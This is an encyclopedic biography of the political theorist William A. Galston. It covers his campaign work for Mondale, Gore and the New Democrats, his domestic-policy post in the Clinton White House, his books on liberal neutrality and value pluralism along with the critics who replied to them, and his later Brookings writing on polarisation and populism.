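# William A. Galston: political theorist, presidential adviser and columnist

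## Education, campaigns and the Clinton White House, 1963–2005

William A. Galston (born 1946) is an American political theorist who has worked in universities, research institutes and Democratic Party politics. His theoretical books defend the liberal state, one with constitutional limits on power and protected individual rights. He now works at Brookings, a Washington research institute, whose profile *William A. Galston* lists nine books, work on six presidential campaigns and a post in the Clinton White House.

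Galston treats these careers as connected. He thinks political theory should study politics rather than itself, and that a theorist who cares about the results should carry them back into public life. Combining theory and politics has drawn complaints. At an American Political Science Association meeting in 2002 or 2003, a British commentator objected that one of his books owed more to the rebuilding of the Democratic Party than to theory. Galston told this story in the Miller Center's *William Galston Oral History*, an interview recorded at the University of Virginia over two days in April 2004. He spoke frankly, nearly nine years after leaving office, but warned his interviewers that he was unreliable on the order and details of events.

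### Cornell, Chicago and Texas

Galston earned his BA at Cornell in 1967. The political philosopher Allan Bloom was the teacher who inspired him most, and he also studied constitutional law and ancient history. He then went to the University of Chicago, where he earned an MA in 1969 and a PhD in 1973. His studies there were interrupted when he received his draft notice in September 1968. He reported for induction into the Army the following February, but a sergeant who needed two more recruits for the Marines picked him out of the line. He left the Marine Corps as a sergeant and finished his Chicago doctorate as a kind of correspondence course, working from Boston on a dissertation about Immanuel Kant's essays on history.

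By then the academic job market had collapsed. After a year of looking, Galston found a one-year post at the University of Texas in Austin, where he ended up teaching government for nearly a decade. In 1976 he volunteered for Jimmy Carter's campaign in Texas. Four years later he doubted that Carter could win again and was not sure he wanted him to, but he could not join his neoconservative friends in supporting Ronald Reagan.

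### Anderson, Mondale and Gore

In the spring of 1980 Galston took a train to Washington and offered his services to John Anderson, a Republican congressman who was running for president as an independent, though he knew nobody in the campaign. He first worked on policy and was writing speeches by the autumn. Anderson's mixture of progressive aims and fiscal caution appealed to him, and Galston's first public writing on policy was a *New York Times* article about the federal deficit. Walter Mondale, Carter's former vice president, apparently noticed the article. From June 1982 to November 1984 Galston was issues director of Mondale's presidential campaign.

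Mondale lost heavily to Reagan, and Galston spent the next several years working out why. By 1986 he had concluded that the Democrats' New Deal programme had served the country well for almost half a century but was now exhausted. He thought a party that kept repeating it would have little to offer on new problems, and that voters would notice. He wanted to show that a party with progressive ideals could still be practical in office. But he did not reject everything in Mondale's campaign. Mondale had run on reducing the deficit, and Galston later described Clinton's 1993 economic programme as Mondale's 1984 proposal with a few details changed.

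The New Democrats, who from the mid-1980s sought to move their party toward the political centre, had reached a similar view. Their main organisation was the Democratic Leadership Council (DLC), which grew out of southern politicians' alarm at the Mondale campaign. Galston became involved with it in 1987 but never held a post there. Southern Democrats first tried to change the party through its rules, by concentrating their states' primaries on one day, "Super Tuesday", in the hope of helping a moderate. In 1988 Galston backed one such moderate, Senator Al Gore of Tennessee, and joined his campaign as an adviser a few weeks before Super Tuesday. Gore won five of the primaries and came second in five more, but Michael Dukakis won the largest states and the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson also did well. Galston concluded that new rules could not reorient a party whose moderate voters had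 stopped turning out.

That June, with Dukakis seventeen points ahead in the polls, Galston told the columnist David Broder that Dukakis would lose to George H. W. Bush. Dukakis's defeat gave Galston confidence in his analysis, and early in 1989 he presented it to the DLC's annual convention, on a panel that included Jackson. Jackson and Senator Charles Robb of Virginia then argued angrily in public.

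### *The Politics of Evasion*

Galston then spent the spring and summer turning the speech into a paper with Elaine Kamarck, a political scientist at the Progressive Policy Institute, the DLC's research arm. In *The Politics of Evasion*, Galston and Kamarck (1989) argued that Democrats, who had lost five of the last six presidential elections, were explaining their defeats in ways that let them avoid changing. Galston and Kamarck called three of these explanations myths.

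One was what Galston and Kamarck called "liberal fundamentalism", the belief that the party's nominees lost because they were not liberal enough. If it were true, Mondale and Dukakis should have done clearly worse than Carter, the last Democrat to win, among the party's most loyal voters, but exit polls by CBS and the *New York Times* did not show this.

| Share voting for the Democrat | Carter, 1976 (won) | Mondale, 1984 (lost) | Dukakis, 1988 (lost) |
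|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 74% | 71% | 82% |
| Black voters | 83% | 91% | 89% |
| Independents | 48% | 36% | 43% |
| Conservatives | 30% | 18% | 19% |

They estimated that the loss of conservatives explained more than half of the fall from Carter's 50 per cent of the vote to Dukakis's 45. Primaries made the problem worse because working-class voters were voting in them less, leaving them increasingly to affluent liberals. In Illinois, people with family incomes below $25,000 cast 53 per cent of the Democratic primary vote in 1984 and 35 per cent in 1988. Because the income bands stayed fixed, inflation accounts for some of that drop, but hardly all of it.

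The "myth of mobilization" was the belief that Democrats could keep their message and win by bringing non-voters to the polls. A survey taken after the 1988 election suggested that Bush would have won by more if everyone had voted. Galston and Kamarck also relied on the political analyst Ruy Teixeira, who calculated that Dukakis would still have lost by 2.5 million votes if black and Hispanic turnout had exceeded white turnout by ten percentage points. By their own state-by-state estimates, he would have gained only Illinois and Maryland if black turnout had matched the national white rate, and Louisiana as well if it had reached 68 per cent. A more hopeful study, which Jackson often quoted, assumed that every newly mobilised black voter would choose Dukakis and that white turnout would not change in response. Galston and Kamarck pointed to North Carolina's 1984 Senate race, where a drive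 to register black voters was met by a larger one among white conservatives.

Their third target was the "congressional bastion", the idea that the party must be healthy because it still controlled Congress. They argued that incumbency was hiding a slow realignment. In 1988, 98 per cent of the House members who sought re-election won, regardless of how their party did in the presidential race, while the Democrats' lead in party identification had shrunk from fifteen points to two. They predicted that Republicans would win Congress, as they had the presidency, as incumbents retired and younger, more Republican voters replaced older ones.

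They argued that the next nominee should be credible on defence, respect the moral sentiments of average Americans, be firm on crime and offer a progressive economic message built on effort and upward mobility. They believed voters would not listen to a Democrat's economic case until they trusted the candidate on security and values.

Much of this rests on comparison with a single winner, Carter. His 1976 victory is an odd benchmark for a normal Democratic coalition, because he was a southern evangelical running two years after Watergate, and he won narrowly. The argument against relying on turnout is stronger, because it holds even under assumptions that favour the other side.

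Democrats to the left of Galston and Kamarck had a different remedy. The journalist Robert Kuttner had already looked to economic discontent to rebuild the Democratic majority in *The Life of the Party*. *On Kuttner's The Life of the Party*, a review in *Dissent*, quotes his warning that playing to socially liberal suburbs is "lethal to the long-term fortunes of the Democratic coalition". Galston and Kamarck agreed with Kuttner about that danger, but disagreed with him about whether a bolder economic message could win back working-class voters by itself. Exit polls cannot settle that question because they show which voters a party has lost, not what would win them back.

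Race made the argument more bitter. Galston and Kamarck insisted that the party's commitment to racial justice should not waver, but they denied that race explained every defeat. Critics suspected that moderation would come at black voters' expense. After black Democrats won several prominent elections in November 1989, The Nation's *Moderates' Day?* attacked the conventional explanation that they had won through moderation. The magazine objected that this "moderation" in practice meant catering to white fears and keeping Jackson at a distance. A later critique on the website empathyeducates treats the 1989 paper as the New Democrats' case against liberals and complains that the DLC's thinkers never attacked conservatives as fervently. When the economist Jeff Faux published "The Myth of the New Democrats" in 1993, a defender of the movement replied in The American Prospect that dismissing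 the movement's ideas as "conservative" was a way of evading them.

Stan Greenberg, who became Clinton's pollster, writes in Greenberg Research's *The Real Lesson for All Factions of the Democratic Party* that the paper persuaded him completely at the time, though he now finds Galston and Kamarck little help in understanding the country. Galston and Kamarck (2022) returned to the theme in *The New Politics of Evasion*, warning that neglecting swing voters could bring back Donald Trump.

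The paper's most important reader was Bill Clinton, then governor of Arkansas. When Galston first spoke seriously with him, at a DLC retreat in 1990, Clinton had already absorbed its argument. Galston advised the 1992 campaign from outside, mostly by telephone. Clinton's promise to "end welfare as we know it" came closest to the paper's advice. In a Boston Review reply to the historian Rick Perlstein, Galston maintained that New Democrats had proposed welfare reform out of conviction, not as a tactic. Clinton's victory did not fully test the 1989 strategy, because the Cold War had ended. Galston concedes that credibility as commander-in-chief, which he had thought indispensable, had for the moment stopped mattering.

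### Deputy assistant to the President

After the election Galston led two transition groups, which drew up plans for the national service programme that became AmeriCorps and for direct federal lending to students. He expected to go back to teaching, but less than a week before the inauguration in January 1993 he accepted a post as deputy assistant to the President for domestic policy.

The job put him on the Domestic Policy Council, the White House staff that coordinates the domestic departments, under Carol Rasco, an aide from Clinton's Arkansas years. Of the two deputies, Bruce Reed handled welfare and crime, and Galston handled education, training and national service, as well as other subjects including farming and religion. He had almost no staff of his own. He wrote Clinton short memoranda on where the President's aims conflicted with those of Congress or a department, and he learned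 from career officials at the budget office which ideas had failed before. He counted votes and spent perhaps a fifth of his time on Capitol Hill. When a court ruling threatened to take widely used pesticides off the market during the growing season, he brought the departments concerned together and worked through about two dozen disputed points, which took more than a year.

Robert Rubin's National Economic Council ran the economic plan, and a separate task force answering to Hillary Clinton ran health care, so Galston did not control the largest decisions. The economic plan still limited his work by holding down domestic spending, and the first education budget rose barely enough to cover inflation.

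The administration therefore had to begin education reform with something cheap. Its leading bill, Goals 2000, built on an agreement between the first President Bush and the state governors. States would set standards for what pupils should learn, and a federal body would assess whether those standards were adequate but would not impose its own. Clinton and his education secretary, Richard Riley, had both worked on reforms of this kind when they were southern governors. They wanted Congress to pass Goals 2000 first and then use it as the template for renewing the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, the main federal law on aid to schools.

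Most congressional Democrats wanted the reverse. By Galston's account, they thought schools mainly needed more money and feared that new standards would become obstacles for poor children. Many Republicans denounced a "national school board". Some of the White House's best allies were moderate Republicans and governors, which further angered House Democrats.

The dispute came to a head when a group of governors, with the Republican Carroll Campbell of South Carolina prominent among them, signed a letter objecting to the way negotiations with the House were going. Riley's department asked Clinton for help. Galston and Michael Cohen, an adviser to Riley, drafted a letter siding with the governors, which Clinton signed. In his haste, Galston failed to consult the White House office that dealt with Congress. The head of that office and William Ford, the Democrat who chaired the House education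 committee, were both furious. Ford then compromised more than Clinton did.

Congress passed the bill, one of nine education measures it had approved by October 1994. Galston told the Miller Center that hardly anyone else in the White House had noticed the nine measures until he wrote Clinton a memorandum about them. He regards Goals 2000 as a forerunner of the No Child Left Behind Act, the school accountability law that George W. Bush pushed through Congress with bipartisan support. His evidence shows legislative success but not better schooling, and he understood the difference. When he had asked officials for rigorous evaluations of Head Start, the preschool programme for poor children, they told him that no serious long-term study existed. He concluded that in one area after another the government was spending billions without knowing what worked.

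### The defeat of 1994

In October 1994 Galston publicly predicted heavy Democratic losses. He remembers people gasping at the senior staff meeting on the morning after the election, as an aide read out the names of more than fifty defeated House Democrats. Republicans had taken the House for the first time in forty years. In their 1989 paper, Galston and Kamarck had expected the Democrats' "congressional bastion" to erode gradually and had warned of Senate losses in 1992, but Clinton took office with comfortable majorities in both chambers.

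Galston's explanation is that voters felt cheated because Clinton campaigned as a different kind of Democrat and then governed as a familiar one. He believes Clinton's fatal choice was to put health care before welfare reform, as congressional leaders urged. The health plan collapsed, and the welfare bill was not ready until the summer of 1994. If Clinton had gone to the voters with welfare reform in hand, Galston says, the history of his presidency would have been "totally different".

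This is the recollection of a participant whose faction lost the argument inside the White House, and no one can test the alternative. Galston also says that the deficit plan and the North American Free Trade Agreement, both of which he supported, hurt Clinton badly in 1994. By that account, the New Democrats' agenda contributed to the defeat along with the liberal one.

The election briefly brought Galston into favour. He began receiving invitations to strategy meetings, and in January 1995 he organised a dinner at Camp David where about a dozen scholars and writers advised the President. He had those who thought Clinton too timid a progressive speak first, followed by those who thought he was not enough of a New Democrat. But the consultant Dick Morris soon dominated strategy. Galston's deepest regret about the period is that Morris's influence made New Democratic ideas look like just an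 election tactic. Galston left the White House on 31 May 1995 for family reasons.

### Maryland and civic renewal

Galston returned to the University of Maryland, where he had been appointed in 1988. He told his interviewers that the university had approached him that spring, and the title page of *The Politics of Evasion* lists him there in September 1989. He held a joint appointment in the school of public affairs and the Institute for Philosophy and Public Policy, which he directed after his White House service. He later became Saul Stern Professor and acting dean of the School of Public Policy.

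Galston advised Gore again in 1999 and 2000, mainly on education and on whether religious groups should receive public money to provide social services. Gore had two teams debate the funding question. Galston wrote an eight-page memorandum in favour, while the law professor Christopher Edley led the case for strict separation of church and state, and Gore sided with Galston.

Galston's main practical work in these years grew out of White House meetings he had organised on his own initiative, to which he invited scholars, foundations and local organisations to discuss citizenship and community. He tried to persuade Clinton to appoint a presidential commission on the state of American citizenship. Clinton was interested but never quite agreed, so people from the meetings helped to create one outside government, the National Commission on Civic Renewal. Galston became its executive director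 in 1996. Its chairmen were William Bennett, a Republican former education secretary, and Sam Nunn, a Democratic former senator.

Galston was also the first director of a research centre called CIRCLE (the Center for Information and Research on Civic Learning and Engagement), which studies how young people learn about public life and take part in it. He held that post and his Maryland professorship before moving to Brookings in January 2006.

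## The theory of the liberal state, 1975–2005

Galston wrote his main theoretical books in the same decades as his campaign and government work. *Kant and the Problem of History* (1975), which grew out of his dissertation, examined Kant's hope that history leads toward a just political order even when individuals act selfishly. In *Justice and the Human Good* (1980), he argued that a theory of justice needs an account of what is good for human beings. He used that claim to criticize his fellow liberals in *Liberal Purposes* (1991). The book won the Spitz award of the Conference for the Study of Political Thought, according to his Brookings Institution curriculum vitae (2016).

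### The case against neutrality

When Galston wrote *Liberal Purposes*, many leading liberal philosophers defended state neutrality, the view that government should not favour any particular conception of the good life. The idea built on John Rawls's 1971 attack on "perfectionism", the attempt to identify superior ways of living and make them goals of politics, and Ronald Dworkin and Bruce Ackerman developed it. According to Lund, a critic who compares Galston with Dworkin, they reasoned that because citizens disagree about how to live, a state that enforces one answer must either assume that the answer is infallible or let some group, perhaps the majority, decide for everyone else. In both cases, they argued, the state fails to treat the remaining citizens as equals.

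Galston opens his attack on the neutralists in *Liberalism and the neutral state*, a chapter of *Liberal Purposes*, by arguing that nobody can justify a form of political life without some view of what is good for individuals. He then claims that the neutralists hold such a view without admitting it. They all assume, he says, that human life has worth, that it is good for people to have purposes and fulfil them, and that reason should constrain what societies and individuals do.

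Some people reject these assumptions. A nihilist thinks human life has no moral significance, and some religious believers think that nothing on earth matters compared with the afterlife. A state that rests on the worth of life, purpose and reason therefore takes a side against them, even if most citizens agree with it. Galston concludes that liberals should state their view of the good openly and defend it, because hiding it makes their theories less rigorous and leaves the liberal state needlessly open to attack.

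He also linked rising crime and divorce to liberal theorists' neglect of the culture that free institutions depend on, and he saw a moral gap between American elites and ordinary citizens. Two years earlier, he and Kamarck had made a similar complaint about the Democratic Party.

### Goods and virtues

The goods that Galston thinks a liberal state may promote are deliberately general.

| Good | What it covers |
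|---|---|
| Life | The worth of human existence itself |
| Normal development | Basic capacities such as speech, movement and sociability |
| Purpose | Having aims and fulfilling them |
| Freedom | Pursuing one's interests, expressing one's personality and taking responsibility for one's ends |
| Rationality | Enough reason to take part in the economy and to persuade others instead of forcing or manipulating them |
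| Relationships | A network of significant ties to other people |
| Satisfaction | Pleasure in one's real accomplishments |

Galston called this a "minimal perfectionism" because it describes decent human functioning without prescribing a whole way of life. The goods can conflict with one another, and they compete with equality and with agency, people's capacity to direct their own lives. Promoting a good does not usually mean forcing it on anyone. Galston gives three reasons for restraint: liberals respect agency, some goods are worthless unless people sincerely embrace them, and a government strong enough to impose a good may do more harm than the good is worth.

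The liberal virtues are character traits that a liberal state needs in its citizens. Galston (1988), in *Liberal Virtues*, had distinguished virtues that are valuable in themselves from virtues that help to preserve a society, and *Liberal Purposes* is mainly about the second kind. Every state needs courage and obedience to law. A diverse society also needs tolerance, independence, and families that pass these traits on. A market economy needs enterprising founders, punctual workers, and people who can adapt and put off some gratification. Representative government needs voters with some self-discipline and leaders patient enough not to pander to them. Not everyone must have these virtues, but Galston thinks that if too few people do, no constitutional arrangements can make up for the lack.

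This led him to defend some traditional morality on what he called "functional" grounds. He argued that a government may support a moral rule if there is a plausible link, "not necessarily conclusive", between the rule and something a liberal society needs. For example, he favoured waiting periods and compulsory counselling for parents who wanted to divorce. He did not think a government should enforce a moral rule merely because religion or custom prescribed it.

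### The neutralists' reply

Charles Larmore, another defender of neutrality, had already narrowed the idea in 1987. He argued that governments should be neutral in the reasons they give for their policies, not in the policies' effects. A government that builds a road through farmland makes a farming life harder, but it remains neutral if it justifies the road by transport needs rather than by the superiority of city life.

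Rawls also denied that neutrality means doing without values. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) called it a misunderstanding to think that a liberal conception of justice can use only instrumental ideas of the good. By 1993 he described his theory as a moral conception that applies only to political, social and economic institutions. He built it on ideas of freedom and equality that citizens of a democracy can share whatever their religion or philosophy.

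Rawls and Larmore can therefore accept much of what Galston says about hidden assumptions and still deny that it refutes them. They claimed only that a neutral state does not rank its citizens' ways of life, not that it has no values. Their critics answer that fewer people hold the shared ideas than Rawls and Larmore suppose. The political theorist Brian Barry, for example, doubted that anyone who was not already fairly liberal would accept neutrality.

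The disagreement about policy is also smaller than it looks. Every state assumes some goods, but that alone does not show that a state may promote marriage or the work ethic. Galston needs his functional argument to show that, and it appeals to the health of institutions, which a neutralist could also accept as a reason. Harris, in *Reconstructing Galston's conception of state neutrality*, maintains that any political morality suited to modern Western societies, even a perfectionist one, will include some conception of neutrality. The two sides still dispute how far a government may go beyond widely shared goods, and whether it may use force when it does.

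Lund is mainly concerned with the use of force. Dworkin held that nothing can make a person's life better if that person does not endorse it. Galston disagreed, pointing out that societies restrain heroin addicts and send children to school without waiting for their consent. Lund replies that people in such cases will probably come to approve of what others made them do, and that Galston gives agency no special weight in cases where they will not. Lund argues that a "plausible" link to the public good then becomes enough to justify coercion, and that officials less liberal than Galston could find such links for a great many things. Lund's most telling example is the flag salute, where in 1991 Galston treated exemptions for conscientious objectors as a prudent judgment about social harm, not as a matter of principle.

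### From autonomy to diversity

Galston's next important article, "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995), was about what a liberal state exists to protect. One liberal tradition, which he traced to the Enlightenment, values autonomy. Autonomy in his sense requires a developed capacity to examine one's own beliefs and criticise the customs of one's community. The other tradition values diversity and goes back to the Reformation, when Europeans had to learn to live with religious differences they could not settle. Galston sided with the second tradition. He argued that a government that promotes autonomy works against citizens who live by faith or inherited custom, and so reduces the variety that liberalism should protect.

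This was partly a change of emphasis. A note in *Liberal Purposes* (1991) had already described liberalism as "about the protection of diversity, not the valorization of choice". But in that book Galston had mostly asked what a state may do to form good citizens, and he was now asking what limits the state must respect.

He explained the change at a forum on *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), the book that developed the article's argument. In the transcript, the Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom* (2002), he recalls watching angry Christians enter politics during the Mondale campaign, in reaction to what they saw as the Democrats' secularism. He wanted a defence of liberal democracy that both believers and unbelievers could accept. When he was young, he had been attracted to Aristotle's claims that one way of life is best for human beings and that the political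 community rightly directs every other association, but he had come to doubt both.

Galston replaced Aristotle's single best life with value pluralism, which he took from the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin. On this view, good and bad are objectively different, but there are many genuine goods, which can conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. A life of scholarship and a life of prayer may both be good without either being better. This is not relativism, because some things are plainly evil and no human being would willingly do without certain goods, such as security and decent material provision.

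Galston replaced Aristotle's all-directing community with political pluralism, the view that authority has several independent sources, including parents, churches, voluntary associations and the state. On this view, governments regulate families and churches but did not create them, so these bodies need not be run democratically. A church may restrict the priesthood to men, although a business may not do the same with its management. Galston agreed with the Supreme Court that the Boy Scouts had a right to exclude a gay member, but he hoped boycotts would make them change their minds.

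These limits on government protect expressive liberty, the freedom to live by one's own deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning. Galston (2002), in *Three Sources of Liberal Pluralism*, gives the example of Spanish and Portuguese Jews, whom the Inquisition forced to choose between persecution and giving up their religious practices. The example also shows why he does not base this liberty on autonomy. Most Jews are born Jewish, and many believe that the commandments bind them whether or not they accept them. They still suffer a grave loss if a government stops them from living as Jews.

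Galston combines the three ideas into a rule that people may live as their convictions require unless the state can show good reason to stop them. If no way of life is best for everyone, a government cannot justify coercion by claiming to impose the best one. If parents and associations have authority of their own, it cannot treat their independence as a privilege that it may withdraw. Good reasons for the state to intervene include settling conflicts between groups, protecting individual rights, preventing great evils and maintaining the conditions of a liberal society, such as an education that teaches tolerance. With the phrase "no free exercise for Aztecs," Galston gives human sacrifice as an extreme case of what the state may forbid.

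The rule led Galston to change his mind about compulsory flag salutes. *Freedom of Conscience* (Galston, 2004), a lecture he gave in 2003, compares two Supreme Court decisions about Jehovah's Witnesses, who regard saluting the flag as idolatry. In 1940 the Court allowed a school board to compel the salute for the sake of national unity, and in 1943 it reversed itself. Galston thinks the 1943 decision was right because the state met none of the three conditions it had to meet: the harm it feared had to be real, the policy had to be connected with that harm, and the remedy had to do as little damage to liberty as possible. He now called protection of the "sphere of intellect and spirit" the most fundamental of human liberties, a principle missing from his 1991 treatment of the issue.

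Stephen Macedo, a Princeton theorist who debated Galston at the forum, thought the rule did not suit a pluralist. He argued that if public questions set one good against another, legislatures should weigh the goods case by case, whereas a standing presumption in favour of diversity puts "a heavy finger on one side of the scale". Churches could demand exemptions even from zoning laws. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff pointed out that no liberal thinks government should have unlimited authority, so Galston's disagreement with other liberals is about how often the state can meet its burden.

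### Amish farmers and Tennessee schoolbooks

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) was the case that best fit Galston's rule. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers kept their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, at home after the eighth grade because they believed high school would draw the children away from their faith and community. A local court fined the men five dollars each, but the Supreme Court sided with them. It found that the Amish trained their young people for work in a self-supporting community, and that Wisconsin had not shown that another year or two of school was important enough to override their religion.

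Galston (1999), in *Expressive Liberty, Moral Pluralism, Political Pluralism*, reads *Yoder* together with two decisions from the 1920s, in which the Court struck down a Nebraska ban on teaching in foreign languages and an Oregon law that required all children to attend public schools. He draws two principles from these cases. The first is that parents and the state share authority over education. The state may require that children be educated and set minimum standards, but parents have wide discretion about how to meet them. The second is that there are some things a liberal state may not do even to produce good citizens. In *Yoder* the threat to the Amish way of life was serious and the public benefit of overriding it was small, so the state failed to meet its burden.

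*Mozert v. Hawkins* is a harder case. In the 1980s a group of fundamentalist families in Tennessee objected that the reading books in their children's public schools exposed the children to false religious and moral ideas. They wanted different books for their own children, not a ban. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1987. It reasoned that the schools had asked pupils to read and discuss the stories, not to believe them, and that the families remained free to use private schools or teach at home.

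Galston took the parents' side, as Merrill (2006) notes in *À propos de The Practice of Liberal Pluralism de William Galston*, the introduction to a published discussion in which Galston answers a group of French and Canadian philosophers. The presumption in favour of expressive liberty supports his position, since giving a few pupils different books would have been a modest concession. But the Tennessee parents had a weaker claim than the Amish or the Jehovah's Witnesses, because nobody made their children profess anything and the schools did not threaten the survival of a separate community. The state's interest was also stronger, because reading about people who live and believe differently is an obvious way to teach tolerance, which Galston wants schools to do.

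Both cases raise the question of whose liberty is at stake. The legal philosopher Green, in a review of *Liberal Pluralism*, objects that Galston's principle of letting people lead their own lives ends up letting parents control how their children live. Dropping out of school is different from taking someone else out of it. Galston replies that parents usually understand their children better than officials do, and Green asks whether that is true of religious parents with sceptical children, or straight parents with gay ones. In *Yoder*, Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had heard from only one of the children.

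### Does value pluralism lead to liberalism?

Galston answered his critics in *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism* (2004) and gave value pluralism a fuller defence. He admits in the chapter *Value Pluralism and Its Critics* that the earlier book had lacked this. He argues, for example, that if there were only one kind of good, a person who had chosen the larger amount would have nothing to regret, yet a mother who can save only one of her two children rightly feels regret even though she could not have done better. Speranta Dumitru, one of the philosophers in Merrill's discussion, doubted that this example helps him, because a mother who cares about nothing except her children would feel the same regret.

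John Gray, a British political philosopher, accepts value pluralism but denies that it supports liberalism. Galston (2002) summarises Gray's case in *From Value Pluralism to Liberal Pluralist Politics*. Berlin gave special importance to negative liberty, the freedom to choose one's life without interference. But if goods have no overall ranking, liberty cannot rank above the rest. Lives of habit, tradition and obedience can also be good, and a regime that protects them may be as legitimate as a liberal one. Gray concludes that political theory should seek peaceful coexistence between different regimes rather than the spread of liberal rights.

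Galston answers that the most important liberty here is freedom from imprisonment, including imprisonment in a way of life one cannot accept. Pluralism gives people who prefer a life of obedience a good defence against a government that wants to reform them, but no right to force others into that life or to hold on to members who have lost their faith. He asks why, if many ways of life are good, one person should serve merely as a means to another's.

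The American philosopher Robert Talisse raises a more general objection. Boutland (2017) groups him with Gray among the critics who argue that if values are incommensurable, with no common measure, their plurality cannot favour any particular value, including a liberal one. Arneson, in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, likewise denies that pluralism creates any presumption in favour of liberty. Galston concedes part of this. He told Merrill's group that there is "no direct road from value pluralism to tolerance". In his view, pluralism does rule out one argument for repression, that the government knows the single best way to live. He adds that a pluralist can believe in strong presumptions, such as the duty to keep a promise, without believing that anything overrides everything else.

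That is a weaker claim than the subtitle of *Liberal Pluralism*, "The Implications of Value Pluralism for Political Theory and Practice", may suggest. A ruler could admit that many ways of life are good and still impose one of them for the sake of order, or because it is no worse than the others. Galston objects that people are not merely means to one another's ends, but this moral principle does not follow from the plurality of goods. Green also argues that most plausible moral theories, even utilitarianism, support a presumption against coercion. Galston's politics may therefore be sound even if value pluralism supports it less than he thinks.

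### The right to leave

Galston's theory lets groups govern themselves by illiberal rules, so it relies heavily on their members' freedom to leave. The feminist political theorist Susan Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that women often lack this freedom in practice. Girls in patriarchal communities may receive less schooling than their brothers, marry early and learn to see obedience as part of their nature, so those with the most reason to leave are the least able to. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she adds that people find it hard to question constraints that have shaped their whole lives, and that older women may feel a need to impose them on younger ones.

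Galston agrees that a merely formal right to leave is not enough, and he gives the state a duty to ensure that members can leave in practice. A commune therefore may not keep all the property of those who go, and a group may not bring up its children in a way that destroys any meaningful capacity to choose. He calls these conditions the tests against imprisonment and brainwashing. He also says other countries have a collective duty to ensure that people who leave a whole society have somewhere to go. But he will not require schools to turn every child into a critic of the community. He accuses Okin of "civic totalism", the wish to rebuild every part of life around one idea of justice, and he considers that wish tyrannical.

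The Canadian philosopher Daniel Weinstock told Galston that these conditions would commit him to something much like the autonomy he rejects. If people must know about other ways of life and be psychologically and practically able to take them up, Weinstock argued, the state will have to intervene heavily in education. Galston insisted that avoiding brainwashing takes far less than that. The distinction is reasonable, but he does not say how much schooling lies between avoiding brainwashing and promoting autonomy, and a court would need to know this in a case like *Yoder*.

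A right to leave also does not protect a child whom a group harms before she is old enough to use it. When Merrill asked about female genital cutting, Galston found it more troubling than male circumcision, which he accepts, but said he was "not sure what to think". His own theory gives him grounds for a firmer answer, since it lets the state prevent great evils and protect individual rights whatever a group believes.

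## Brookings, the newspaper column and the books on populism, 2006–2026

Galston joined Brookings as a senior fellow in January 2006 and still works there. He was the first holder of its Ezra K. Zilkha Chair in Governance Studies, named for the investor and Brookings trustee who endowed it. According to Brookings, the holder's task is to examine American political institutions and, where appropriate, recommend reforms.

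Political polarisation has been one of Galston's main subjects there. He believes the two parties have moved apart over two generations and that Washington is now caught in a cycle. Gridlock frustrates voters, who give one party control of the government. That party overreaches, voters punish it, and divided government brings back the gridlock. In 2010 he helped found No Labels, a group that tried to get Republicans and Democrats in Congress to work together.

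Since 2013 he has also written "Politics & Ideas", a column in *The Wall Street Journal*. He writes mostly about elections, the parties and domestic policy, and more recently about artificial intelligence. The *Journal*'s opinion pages are conservative. Galston is a Democrat who opposes Donald Trump, but he shares many of his readers' objections to the Democratic left. In Brookings' *Anger, Fear, Domination* (2025), the transcript of a book launch, he says *Journal* readers will know he is no fan of the Democratic Socialists of America, whose platform he calls misguided and dangerous.

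The column was weekly for years, but it is unclear whether it still is. Civitas Institute's *William Galston*, a biography posted beside a notice for an April 2026 event, calls it weekly. However, the biography omits his 2025 book, so it is probably older. A reviewer still described him as a *Journal* columnist in October 2025.

### What populists accept and what they attack

Galston began writing about European populism for Brookings around 2010. He did not expect a populist to win in the United States, and he made public remarks about Trump's chances in 2016 that he later called unwise. In his book *Anti-Pluralism* (2018), he tried to explain what had happened on both continents.

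In his lecture *The Populist Challenge to Liberal Democracy*, which covers the same ground as the book, Galston (2018) divides liberal democracy into four parts.

| Part | Meaning | Populists' attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Republican principle | The people are the only source of legitimate authority | Accept it |
| Democracy | Citizens are equal, nearly all adults are citizens, and majorities decide | Accept majority rule |
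| Constitutionalism | Lasting institutions organise power and set limits on those who hold it | Distrust it when it obstructs the majority |
| Liberalism | Government may not enter a certain sphere of private life, even if the majority wants it to | Distrust it most |

Under these definitions, a majority can treat a minority badly and still be democratic. Galston's example is the Athenian assembly that condemned Socrates, which may have been wrong but acted democratically. A populist leader can therefore win elections and keep holding them while weakening the courts, the press and the rights of minorities. Viktor Orbán, then prime minister of Hungary, called his own system "illiberal democracy".

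Some scholars see merit in this, arguing that elites had moved economic and regulatory decisions to bodies that voters could not influence, and that populism restores some democracy. Galston thinks this account leaves out something more important, which is how populists define the people. Following the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, he argues that they imagine a people with a single will and set of interests, wholly virtuous and opposed to a corrupt elite. Populists on the right usually define the people by ethnicity, and those on the left by class. Anyone outside the definition loses the claim to an equal share in government, and populists come to see compromise with opponents as a deal with evil.

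Galston defends liberal limits on democracy, but he also thinks populists damage democracy itself, because they narrow the group of citizens who count even when they don't interfere with voting. This argument connects the book to his earlier value pluralism, since a free society will always contain people with different interests and ideas of a good life.

He does not apply the definition consistently. He calls populism the enemy of pluralism, and thus of modern democracy, but he also says that not every instance of it threatens liberal democracy. He gives the Brexit referendum as an exception because, in his view, it was about policy. If so, either Brexit was not populist in his sense or populism is less dangerous than he says.

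### Causes and remedies

Galston first thought the causes of populism were economic. Voters had deferred to elites and experts as long as living standards kept rising. Then competition from developing countries hurt manufacturing, growth became concentrated in a few large cities, and the recession that began in late 2007 discredited the people in charge. American middle-class families did not regain their earlier income until 2017.

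He came to think this was only part of the truth. Governments had handled immigration in ways the public did not support, and many people saw the newcomers as a threat to their culture and safety as well as their jobs. A new elite had also formed around higher education, and people without degrees often felt that it looked down on them. Galston believes that being insulted causes even more resentment than being harmed.

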